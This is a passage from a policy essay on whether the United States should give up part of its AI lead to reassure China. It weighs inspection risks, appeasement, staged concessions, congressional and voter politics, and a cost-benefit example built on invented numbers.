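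The leading state could also share narrow AI systems. A model built only to detect disease outbreaks is easier to test for dangerous uses than a general one, and it would do little to help China build its next general model. Defensive systems would reassure China more, but software that finds flaws in a power grid so that engineers can repair them can often help attackers find flaws too.

Each of these makes exploiting the concession less rewarding, but a chip that China could have made itself does little to protect China from a dominant United States.

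### Inspections that reveal too much

Some concessions give a rival access, such as letting its inspectors into data centres to check that a promised slowdown is real. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states so often refuse such access, and why there have been few agreements to limit weapons even though they would save both sides money. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers that state, and that often no amount of monitoring meets both conditions.

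Iraq in the 1990s is an example of a rival exploiting a concession. UN inspectors had to search widely for banned weapons, which took them close to the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those organisations, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of them. Saddam had real weapons programmes to hide in the early years, but he would have had reason to obstruct the inspectors even without them.

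An example with invented numbers shows how a deal can become impossible. Suppose a state gains 20 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. It complies if the chance of being caught is at least 0.4. Let *a* be the share of its sites and records that inspectors can see, and suppose they catch cheating with probability *a*. The other side can use what the inspectors learn to plan an attack, which succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6*a* and is worth attempting if that probability is above 0.5. So *a* must be at least 0.4 to prevent cheating and no more than 0.5 to prevent an attack. If cheating is harder to spot, so that inspectors catch it with probability 0.6*a*, then *a* must be at least 0.67, so no level of access prevents both cheating and an attack.

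AI is probably one of the harder cases for arms control. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. To tell which, the inspector may need to see training code, records of experiments or the model itself, and someone who saw all this could take home months of American research. A visit would also show where the building gets its power and cooling, which are among the targets for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is especially difficult when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is spread throughout the economy, both of which are true of AI.

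The leader has more research to lose, so equal access favours the rival. But China might also hesitate, since inspections would show the United States how far behind China was and which Chinese sites mattered most.

One reply is to collect only the information the deal needs. In the 1970s the two superpowers counted each other's missile launchers by satellite, without anyone entering a base. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors stood at the gates of a Soviet factory and checked what came out. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that would measure a nuclear warhead and display only whether it passed, keeping its design secret. The secure processors that Aarne and Petrie propose could do something similar for AI by reporting that a chip had been used within the rules without revealing what it computed. Each side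 would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the device.

Inspectors may also need less access if the leader makes a simpler promise. They can confirm from outside that a data centre has shut down, because it stops drawing power. They would need much more access to confirm that a working data centre does only permitted research. A short, complete halt might therefore expose fewer secrets than a long partial slowdown, although it would cost companies more while it lasted.

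People who favour deterrence by sabotage want each side to be able to stop the other, so they might not mind if inspectors learned where to strike. Their reasoning applies to the worry about attack only if both sides are equally exposed, and it doesn't address the risk of stolen research.

### Whether yielding invites more demands

The usual warning against concessions is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. This made Germany's next demand easier to enforce, because the territory contained most of the Czech border fortifications. Six months later Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands without having to fight through those defences.

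*Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Robert Powell, 1996) models a state that is losing power relative to a rival and doesn't know how much that rival wants. Concessions may satisfy a rival with limited aims. But if the rival wants everything, a state that concedes has to fight later, when it is weaker. Conceding can still be rational, because a state that always stands firm will sometimes fight a rival it could have satisfied.

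Suppose that standing firm means a war which leaves the leader with 45, as in the two-stage example. If the leader makes a concession and the rival's aims are limited, it keeps 60. If the rival wants everything, the leader ends up fighting a stronger opponent and keeps only 30. Let *t* be the probability that the rival's aims are limited. The concession is worthwhile if

60*t* + 30(1 − *t*) ≥ 45,

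which means *t* has to be at least 50%. If the concession hardly strengthened the rival, so that a later war still left the leader with 42, a probability of 17% would be enough. The kind of concession can therefore matter as much as the rival's character.

Britain in the 1930s was losing power whatever it did, whereas a state that keeps a growing lead in AI is gaining power. Giving up much of that lead would itself create the weakness that makes later demands dangerous.

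Whether the demands ever stop also depends on what the leader gives. Suppose China would be content with 10 more than it has, but each unit it receives strengthens it enough to demand a further *k*. The leader eventually has to give

10(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = 10/(1 − *k*).

With medicines or a modest income, *k* might be 0.2, which would make the total 12.5. With advanced chips, *k* might be 0.8, which would make the total 50. If *k* is 1 or more, the demands add up without limit.

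Recent chip policy offers some evidence of escalating demands. After Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, Washington offered the far more powerful H200. The Council on Foreign Relations considers it almost certain that China refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic, and if so, the tactic worked. But Beijing then restricted the H200 as well, so bargaining was probably not its only motive. The United States also did not keep yielding, since it never allowed Blackwell sales.

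Other countries might also learn that threats work. Daniel Treisman (2004) argues in *Rational Appeasement* that giving way to one challenger can still be the better policy. The standard advice is to resist every challenger so as to discourage the rest, but this uses up resources and can leave a state too weak to deter anyone else. Around 1900 Britain settled its disputes with the United States largely on American terms and could then concentrate its navy against Germany. An American concession to China over AI would probably not encourage many imitators, because few other countries could seriously threaten the American AI programme.

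A different danger is that the ability to make binding promises can attract extortion. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the legal right to be sued is valuable because it lets a company make promises that others will trust, but an extortionist can rely on such promises too. Suppose China could carry out sabotage that would leave the United States worse off by 15 and China by 2, but has no wish to. China would gain nothing by demanding a share of future AI profits in return for holding back if a dominant United States could later refuse to pay. Once a promise to pay would be binding, China could demand up to 15. Italy faced a similar problem with kidnapping, and in 1991 it began freezing the assets of victims' families so that kidnappers would expect no ransom.

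The leader can respond by limiting in advance what it will agree to. In the two-stage example, a guarantee worth 25 would make the rival expect as much from waiting as from attacking, so any further demand would be for gain rather than security. The leader could make 25 the legal maximum. It should work out the figure from the rival's capabilities before talks begin. Otherwise, the rival will have a reason to build more means of sabotage so that it can demand more.

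The cap on H200 sales is not a firm limit because, as CNAS points out, the administration can change the rule and approve more exports whenever it likes. A firm limit would probably need a law, and Congress has already been fighting over chip exports.

### Paying in instalments

The leader can also divide a concession into parts and hand over each one only after the rival takes a matching step. If the United States wanted to give China 890,000 chips, it could send ten batches of 89,000. It could require China to open another group of data centres to inspection before each new batch. If China stopped cooperating after the first batch, the United States would have lost at most a month of its lead instead of five or six.

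Carnegie suggested using each chip shipment as leverage, but the published conditions for the actual sales concerned American supply, testing and the identity of the buyers. China didn't have to slow down or reveal anything to get the next shipment.

Sharing in instalments can fail if both sides know which batch is the last. Suppose each batch is a gain of 10 to China and each matching step is a loss of 6. After receiving a batch, China can avoid the loss by skipping its step, but it then gives up a net gain of 4 on every later exchange. After the last batch there are no later exchanges, so China has no reason to take the final step. The United States foresees this and doesn't send that batch. The same reasoning then applies to the batch before it, and so on back to the first, so the United States sends nothing.

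The exchange can survive if neither side knows when it will end. Let *r* be the chance, after each batch, that there will be another. China keeps cooperating if

4 × *r*/(1 − *r*) ≥ 6,

so *r* has to be at least 60%. That seems achievable while both sides expect years of competition. It becomes much harder if China thinks the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the next batch may then never come. Instalments are therefore better suited to building trust early than to protecting a bargain just before dominance.

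### What the leader can take back reassures less

Most of these safeguards let the leader stop or reverse a concession if the rival cheats. But the leader can usually reverse it even if the rival has behaved well.

A US offer to let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad again would reassure Beijing very little, because Washington took that access away easily. For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips appeared to be free to rent them in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to roughly 760 H200s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner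 starts renting them out in this way. The president of the Chinese company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The US government even claims that such rentals had been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

| Concession | How the leader can take it back | How the rival could exploit it | What the rival keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | Close the accounts | Train its own models on the answers | Whatever it has learned |
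| Rented chips abroad | Change the rules | Train military models | Models it has already trained |
| Slower progress | Speed up again | Race through the slowdown | Any ground it has gained |
| Chips it owns | Stop new sales and support | Pass them to its armed forces | A few years of useful computing |
| Model weights | It can't | Remove safeguards and build on them | The whole model |

Making a concession larger doesn't solve this. In the two-stage example, the rival needs 25 that the leader can't take back. If the leader can recover 60% of what it gives, it has to give 62.5 to leave the rival sure of 25. If the rival then cheats, the leader recovers 37.5 and loses 25, the same as if it had given 25 outright.

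The two amounts can differ if someone other than the leader decides whether to reverse the concession. A neutral host holding chips in escrow could withdraw them from a rival that cheated but refuse to return them to a leader that simply wanted them back. Both sides would then have to trust the host.

The leader can also look for concessions that add more to the rival's security than they take from its own. A well-protected Chinese nuclear deterrent would make China much safer, while the United States would lose mainly the option of a first strike, which it may never want. If China gained 25 units of security and the United States lost only 5, the United States would be little worse off even if the concession were permanent and China cheated. An American government that wanted to keep the option of a first strike would consider the loss much larger, but China fears exactly that kind of government.

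### How to test these fears

Washington could measure the risk from inspections without involving China. It could give a team of American specialists the same access to a data centre that Chinese inspectors would have, and ask them to find a planted violation. A second team would get the same information and try to work out how to copy the research or disable the site. If some level of access let the first team succeed but not the second, Coe and Vaynman's problem would be solvable at that site. If no level of access did, the two countries would need better monitoring devices before any deal.

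If Beijing releases the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, analysts could judge the effect of chip sales by whether the companies that receive them gain on American developers faster than other Chinese companies do. Analysts may also be able to check what hardware a company used to train its models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models, which suggest that the developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the method proves reliable, it could reveal some kinds of cheating without an inspection.

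China's intentions are harder to test, but its next requests would give some evidence of them. If China offered to let in the H200s only in return for Blackwell chips, the fear of endless demands would look more justified. If it instead asked for protection against a first strike and offered inspections in exchange, that would suggest its aims were limited and a concession could satisfy them.

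## Whether voters, legislators and companies would pay in advance

Even if Washington found a concession that China could not easily exploit and that reduced the risk of war by more than it weakened the United States, a president would have to get it past Congress, the AI companies and the voters. It would also have to survive the next election. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes one of the largest concessions, and a Semafor journalist thought it read "a bit like a fairy tale" because the leaders in it set aside politics and self-interest.

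### Paying for an attack that never comes

The losses from a concession are easy to see. If the United States slows AI development, well-known companies lose revenue. If it places chips abroad as a pledge, those companies risk losing the chips, and the Pentagon has to explain to Congress why it agreed. Nobody can point to the benefit, because it is a war that doesn't happen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States loses 10 units by making a concession that lowers the chance of a war from 3% to 1%. If the war would do 1,000 units of harm, the average gain is 20, so the concession is worth making. But if 100 governments made the same choice, 97 would have had peace anyway, two would avoid a war without anyone knowing, and one would have a war despite the concession. Most voters would see only the loss. If the gain is spread evenly over 20 years, a president who serves for four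 also bears the whole loss of 10 for a gain of only 4.

American voters seem to undervalue prevention. In a 2009 paper, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal spending on natural disasters with election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters know that floods happen but have never seen a preventive attack over AI, so they may value preventing one even less.

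The form of the sacrifice determines who loses and who might support it.

| Sacrifice | Who loses at home | Who might support it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing progress | AI companies and their investors | Voters worried about safety, and companies if the limits bind their competitors too |
| Transferring chips | AI companies that compete with Chinese ones | Chipmakers |
| Transferring model weights | The company that built the model | Hardly anyone |
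| Pledging chips abroad | The companies that own or use them | Few groups so far |

### Promises that outlast a president

China will care about American politics too, because a concession that the next president can cancel reassures it less. In the two-stage example, the rival needs to put the chance that the leader will keep its promise at 71% or higher. If the promise has to survive *n* changes of president, and each new president keeps it with probability *k*, then China stays quiet only if

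*k*ⁿ ≥ 0.71.

*k* has to be about 85% with two changes of president and about 90% with three. Recent history doesn't suggest that *k* is that high. The United States agreed to limit sanctions on Iran in the 2015 nuclear deal but left it in 2018, after one change of president, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

A treaty would be harder to abandon, but two-thirds of the senators present have to approve it, or 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. Even an approved treaty may not last. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences after giving six months' notice. An ordinary law needs fewer votes, usually 60 in the Senate to end debate, and a president can't repeal it alone, though a later Congress can.

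Congress can also break a president's promise. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed in 1943 to work together on the atomic bomb, and in 1944 to continue full cooperation after the war. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, also known as the McMahon Act. It banned sharing atomic secrets with any other country, even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had strengthened the case for secrecy while Congress was debating the law.

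Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in 1952, but the United States did not resume close cooperation on nuclear weapons until 1958. If Congress could cut off nuclear cooperation with an ally for 12 years partly because it didn't know what the president had promised, a secret assurance to China would be worth very little. A public one would be stronger, but it would have to get past legislators who trust China far less than they trusted Britain.

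### Congress and the chip bills

Chip exports are the best guide to how Congress treats measures that would narrow the lead. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before sellers could send them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with the White House's support, and that Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill.

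Opponents of chip sales did better in 2026. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act in January. As introduced in the House, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain sales, and Congress could block a sale by joint resolution. But the president could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

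The Senate included the AI Overwatch Act and two related measures in its version of the defence bill. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling, and the Match Act would compel American allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment (Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In July Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

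The House had passed a defence bill without similar measures. In November, however, the Democrats won control of Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, backed the measures. Allegations of Chinese espionage involving Nvidia, which Beijing calls unfounded, added to the pressure. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put all three measures in the final bill. They were not yet law, but Eastland notes that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

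The current AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict China's use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. A president who wanted to offer such chips as a concession would first have to change the law.

Even sales that hardly narrow the lead can be politically damaging. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) cites House committee records showing that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 chip exports to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Beijing kept most of the chips out, but the Republican congressman Michael McCaul still said that "we are arming China". A president who transferred chips to reassure China would probably face a harsher version of the same attack, without being able to defend the transfers as only business.

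The new measures could also make a later deal easier. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry a way to track their location or inventory, and inspectors could use similar technology to check compliance with a deal. If Congress had 30 days to block a sale and let it through, the sale would have somewhat broader backing than one the president approved alone.

### The White House and the companies

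The Trump administration has shown little interest in giving up any of the lead. In July 2026 Trump said of AI, "We're leading China. We want to keep it that way," as the South China Morning Post reported. He has refused to slow AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, set up a team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have independent board members review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the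 accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed that the companies would hire the auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. The administration also tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in November, so its policy has moved towards protecting the lead.

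The companies have sounded more willing to slow down. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter on pacing AI, and the companies endorsed it. By autumn, after Amodei's essay on the same subject, company leaders were openly calling for a slowdown. Their willingness matters because they would bear much of the cost of a slowdown and could lobby hard against it.

A company loses nothing by endorsing a slower pace until somebody enforces it. It can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. It may also hope for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns in this way. Supporting a slower pace also does not imply supporting a concession to China. Amodei, for example, wants both a slower pace and tighter export controls.

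### What voters say about racing, slowing and sharing

Many Americans would like AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too quickly". According to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

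In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most people wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*). A president could satisfy both wishes only if China also slowed down or the US lead were large enough to give up part of it. The question about speed did not mention what the country might have to give up by slowing down.

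A Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026, came closer to asking whether voters would give up some of the American lead. It made them choose between stricter AI rules and protecting that lead. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose the rules even if that potentially meant ceding the lead to China. That is encouraging for a slowdown, but those voters were choosing safer AI at home rather than trying to reassure China. In a March 2025 survey by the same company, a majority supported slowing China's AI development.

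How much voters appear to value the AI lead depends partly on the survey's response scale. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 to rate the importance of being the world leader in AI from 0 to 10, and 72% chose 6 or higher. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults in late June how important it was that the United States be the world's leader in developing AI. In that survey, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. The two results are closer than 72% and 43% suggest, because a 6 out of 10 is a fairly mild endorsement.

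Pew's survey also found that 36% of respondents thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while only 12% thought the United States was. A president who wanted to give up part of the US lead would have to persuade many voters that it existed. Otherwise they might think the country was falling further behind.

Sharing AI capability with China is much less popular than slowing down, judging by questions about exports. In a survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June 2026, 64% said the government should restrict advanced chip sales when national security requires it, and 25% preferred to maximise exports (AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*). The national security condition makes restriction easy to support, but a plainer question got a similar answer in May, when seven in ten Americans wanted to prohibit companies from selling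 sensitive high-tech products to China (OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs*, 2026).

Negotiation is more popular. In a May 2026 survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 77% of 750 Republican voters supported Trump negotiating an agreement with China and 9% opposed it. But people can support talks without supporting a concession, and in an older survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI. The share who wanted the fastest possible American development rose by 14 points to 33% when that survey raised the prospect of China leading the world in AI, as opponents of a concession certainly would.

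### Whether a hawk could sell a concession

Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, and in 1972 he visited communist China without much fear that voters would call him soft. The political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks later tested whether hawks in general find it easier to make peace. In their survey experiments for *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Americans judged presidents who differed in how hawkish they were and in whether they tried to improve relations with a rival. Hawks had a domestic advantage in making conciliatory moves. People had more confidence in the policy when a hawk chose it, and they were more likely to see that hawk as a moderate. The advantage remained whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

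The last finding matters for AI because a leader who gives something up early can't know whether the rival will respond. But the participants judged imaginary presidents and had not heard months of advertising and speeches against the policy. The experiments were also about improving relations in general, and voters may judge a transfer of military or technological strength more harshly.

Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz also used survey experiments in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), which studies arms control agreements. They argue that a dovish president needs hawkish senators' approval more than a hawkish president does, because voters expect a dove to favour the agreement. The senators can therefore demand more for their votes, typically higher military spending.

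The votes on two nuclear treaties fit this argument. The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 votes to 5. It approved Barack Obama's New START treaty with Russia by 71 to 26 in 2010, after his administration had promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on nuclear weapons facilities. We can't tell from two cases how much each president's reputation mattered, since the treaties and the Senates also differed.

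Similar demands over AI could defeat the purpose of the concession. Suppose the United States gave up 10 units of advantage to reassure China, and senators demanded new AI-enabled weapons worth 6 units in return. China would be only 4 units better off. If it feared the weapons more than the advantage the United States had given up, it might feel less safe than before. A dovish president might therefore need to make a larger concession to reassure China as much, and that would be even harder to pass.

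Trump could have some of the hawk's advantage with Republicans, and their support for his negotiating with China is consistent with that. But nobody asked the same voters about a Democratic president, so the survey doesn't show how much of their support depends on Trump. Republican support also wouldn't stop Democrats from objecting. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure him, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported a heated argument over export controls. A hawk can lose the advantage if the opposition is just as hawkish on the issue.

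### Making the concession cheaper at home

Reciprocity would give a president something to show voters in return for giving up some of the AI lead, because they can see American inspectors entering a Chinese data centre but not a war that China decided against starting. Polling on trade offers a little support. In the survey that OPB reported, seven in ten Americans wanted lower tariffs on China in exchange for Chinese purchases of American farm products. But lower tariffs also make goods cheaper for Americans, so a swap involving AI would probably be harder to sell.

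The government could also compensate companies, and this would cost less if they all had to slow down together. Suppose a company that pauses alone loses 10, of which 3 comes from delayed sales and 7 from customers who switch to a competitor. If every company pauses, each loses only 3, so the government has to pay each one only 3. The companies might need legal protection before they agreed on a common pace, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

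Congress has occasionally spent money to make an adversary's weapons less dangerous. In November 1991, after strong opposition, its leaders dropped a plan to give the collapsing Soviet Union $1 billion in aid. Within weeks, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to allow $400 million for securing and destroying Soviet nuclear weapons. Legislators could see what the money would buy, and the danger of a stolen warhead was easy to explain. But the United States was giving up money, not military strength, and it was paying a rival that had almost ceased to exist.

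The most popular argument for a slowdown would be safety. A president could tell voters that it gives companies time to keep AI under human control, which most of them already want, and hardly mention China. But China would hear the same argument, and a slowdown justified by safety is weaker evidence of good intentions. Suppose that slowing down for three months loses the United States 10 units of advantage but lowers the risk of an accident by an amount worth 12. Even an aggressive government would slow down for that long. A fourth month that lost 4 more units and improved safety by only 1 would be better evidence of good intentions, but voters would be least willing to support that month.

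A slowdown justified by safety could still reassure China if it brought inspections that continued after it ended. It may also last longer, because the next president would have less reason to cancel a popular policy. Since China mainly worries about what a future American government will do, a lasting policy is probably worth more than a slightly clearer signal.

### The limits on China's leaders

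An agreement would also cause political problems for China's leaders at home, whether it required them to open data centres to inspectors or to stay behind. Xi Jinping needs the cooperation of the army and the party, though not the votes of two-thirds of a senate, and Chinese chipmakers benefit when the government keeps American products out. The party has spent decades telling citizens about China's humiliation by foreign powers, and an agreement that kept China permanently second in AI would be hard to reconcile with that story.

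In survey experiments published in 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested how Chinese citizens judge their government in international disputes. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. They approved more of restraint if the government presented it as a way to succeed later. This suggests that Chinese leaders could win public support for acquiescence by saying that China was gaining time to grow stronger. American opponents of the deal would quote those statements in Congress as proof that China intended to exploit the deal.

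Chinese leaders might therefore prefer to keep the terms private, while an American president would need public terms to get them through Congress. Beijing could defend a published agreement between equals more easily than one that openly preserved an American lead, but American voters would have to give up the most under equal terms.

### What evidence to look for

A better survey could measure quite directly how voters would react to giving up part of the lead. Researchers could show voters two possible agreements and ask which they would support, randomly varying how many months of lead the United States gives up, what China does in return, which party's president proposes the agreement, and whether the Pentagon approves. They could then add opponents' likely attacks and see how much support remained. Existing polls test parts of this, but people who want slower AI might react very differently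 to a proposal that also helped China.

Members of both parties are drafting the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal minimum safety standards for powerful models. If companies that endorsed pacing AI lobbied for limits on their own training that a court could enforce, their support would look much more solid. If they backed only voluntary promises, a president should expect them to resist once a slowdown began to reduce their revenue.

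A vote on an actual exchange would show most clearly what Congress would accept. So far it has dealt with chip sales for which China gave almost nothing in return. A president could offer a small, fixed number of chips on condition that China first opened a data centre to inspection. If Congress allowed that sale, it would suggest that opponents of the earlier sales had objected to the poor terms. If Congress blocked it by a wide margin, a president who wanted to reassure China would do better to slow down than to transfer anything.

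## Weighing the costs and gains in a worked example

The same concession could lower the risk of war, leave the United States weaker, and fall apart after an election. A government can compare these effects by putting them on one scale:

net gain = (fall in attack risk × loss from an attack) + (rise in the chance of acquiescence × its value) − security lost with the lead − (chance that the rival exploits the concession × the cost if it does).

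Each effect should count only once, so acquiescence covers only the gain from less racing and from less sabotage short of an attack. The security lost with the lead is what the leader loses even if the rival keeps the bargain, for example because the leader is also weaker against other countries. The loss from exploitation is what it loses on top of that if the rival cheats.

### A moderate and a large sacrifice

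In this example, an attack causes a loss of 100, so lowering the risk of one by one percentage point is worth 1. All the numbers are invented. A moderate sacrifice might be a delay of a few months, with some chips in escrow. A large one might let China almost catch up.

| | Moderate sacrifice | Large sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower attack risk | 10% to 4%: +6 | 10% to 3%: +7 |
| More acquiescence | 20 points × 20: +4 | 30 points × 20: +6 |
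| Security lost with the lead | −5 | −14 |
| Exploitation by the rival | 15% × 30: −4.5 | 20% × 45: −9 |
| Net gain | +0.5 | −10 |

The moderate sacrifice is barely worth making, and the large one clearly isn't. Going from moderate to large adds 13.5 to the costs but only 3 to the gains, because the moderate sacrifice has already removed most of the risk of attack.

A large sacrifice can still be the better choice if a moderate one is too small to change the rival's decision. Suppose the risk of attack starts at 25%, a moderate sacrifice leaves it there, and a large one cuts it to 3%. If everything else stays the same, the moderate sacrifice loses 5.5 and the large one gains 5.

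### What changes the answer

The moderate sacrifice breaks even when it cuts the risk of attack by 5.5 points, only slightly less than the 6 in the example. The other inputs have almost as little room for error. Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the rest the same.

| Input | In the example | Break-even | Less favourable value | More favourable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in attack risk | 6 points | 5.5 points | 2 points: −3.5 | 9 points: +3.5 |
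| Rise in acquiescence | 20 points | 17.5 points | 5 points: −2.5 | 40 points: +4.5 |
| Security lost | 5 | 5.5 | 10: −4.5 | 2: +3.5 |
| Chance of exploitation | 15% | 17% | 40%: −7 | 5%: +3.5 |

The risk of attack before any concession may matter most. If it is only 3% and the sacrifice lowers it to 1%, the net result is −3.5. Even removing the entire risk would leave the United States 2.5 worse off. Someone who thinks an attack is that unlikely should therefore reject this sacrifice, however well it reassures China, unless it harms the United States less or slows the race more.

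The figure of 100 units of harm per attack could also be an average of very different attacks. A 10% risk might consist of a 9.5% chance of a limited strike that does 50 units of harm and a 0.5% chance of a nuclear war that does 1,050. The average is still 100, but more than half of the expected harm comes from the nuclear war. If the concession prevented only limited strikes, cutting the risk by 6 percentage points would avert 3 units of expected harm instead of 6, and the concession would result in a net loss of 2.5 units.

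Domestic politics can easily cancel the gain. If there is a one-in-four chance that the deal collapses after the United States has borne the costs but before it gets any benefit, the average net result is −2. Even a 5% chance of collapse would reduce the average gain to zero. If the United States took on the costs in stages and had borne only half of them when the deal collapsed, a one-in-four chance of collapse would produce a smaller average loss of about 0.8.

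The United States could also make an attack less harmful instead of less likely, which is part of what Frelinger and Mueller propose. If better protection halved the loss from an attack, it would save 5 without any concession, and would be better than the moderate sacrifice if it cost less than 4.5. The two policies are partly substitutes, because once an attack would do only 50 units of harm, the sacrifice prevents less harm and results in a net loss of 2.5.

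### How each view would fill in the numbers

Supporters of the three views disagree about nearly every input. None of them has published such figures, so the table uses invented ones that fit their arguments.

| View | Sacrifice | Less attack | Acquiescence | Lead lost | Exploitation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole lead | Moderate | +1 | +1 | −10 | −12 | −20 |
| | Large | +2 | +2 | −30 | −30 | −56 |
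| Keep the lead, bind its use | Moderate | +5 | +4 | −2 | −2 | +5 |
| | Large | +7 | +6 | −14 | −9 | −10 |
| Let rivals come close to level | Moderate | +3 | +6 | −2 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| | Large | +10 | +30 | −8 | −9 | +23 |

People who want to keep the whole lead think that giving up any part of it would greatly reduce their security. Anthropic warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to enable repression of citizens on an unprecedented scale and perhaps to change the balance of power between countries. Those who want to keep the lead also expect China to cheat. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers broke any limits, and compares this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty. It adds that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up.

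In the table, someone with this view sees a 40% chance that China would exploit a moderate concession, with a loss of 30 if it did, and starts from a 3% risk of attack. Even if they became convinced that an attack was more likely, and that the moderate concession would cut the risk by 6 points as in the main example, they would still expect a net loss of 15.

Patell and Guest take the danger of an attack more seriously, and their approach gives the leader more control over the costs. Both costs of a moderate sacrifice are only 2 in the table, because pledged chips stay in use and out of the rival's hands. A pledge that works this well would be better than the mix of delay and escrow in the main example. But their view offers little reason for a large sacrifice, because handing over capability weakens the leader even when both sides keep their word.

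People who want near-equality, such as Katzke and Futerman, value the lead itself less because they think racing may end in war or a loss of control. The table therefore starts with a 15% risk of attack and values acquiescence at 60 instead of 20. A large sacrifice raises the chance of acquiescence by 50 percentage points, which is worth 30.

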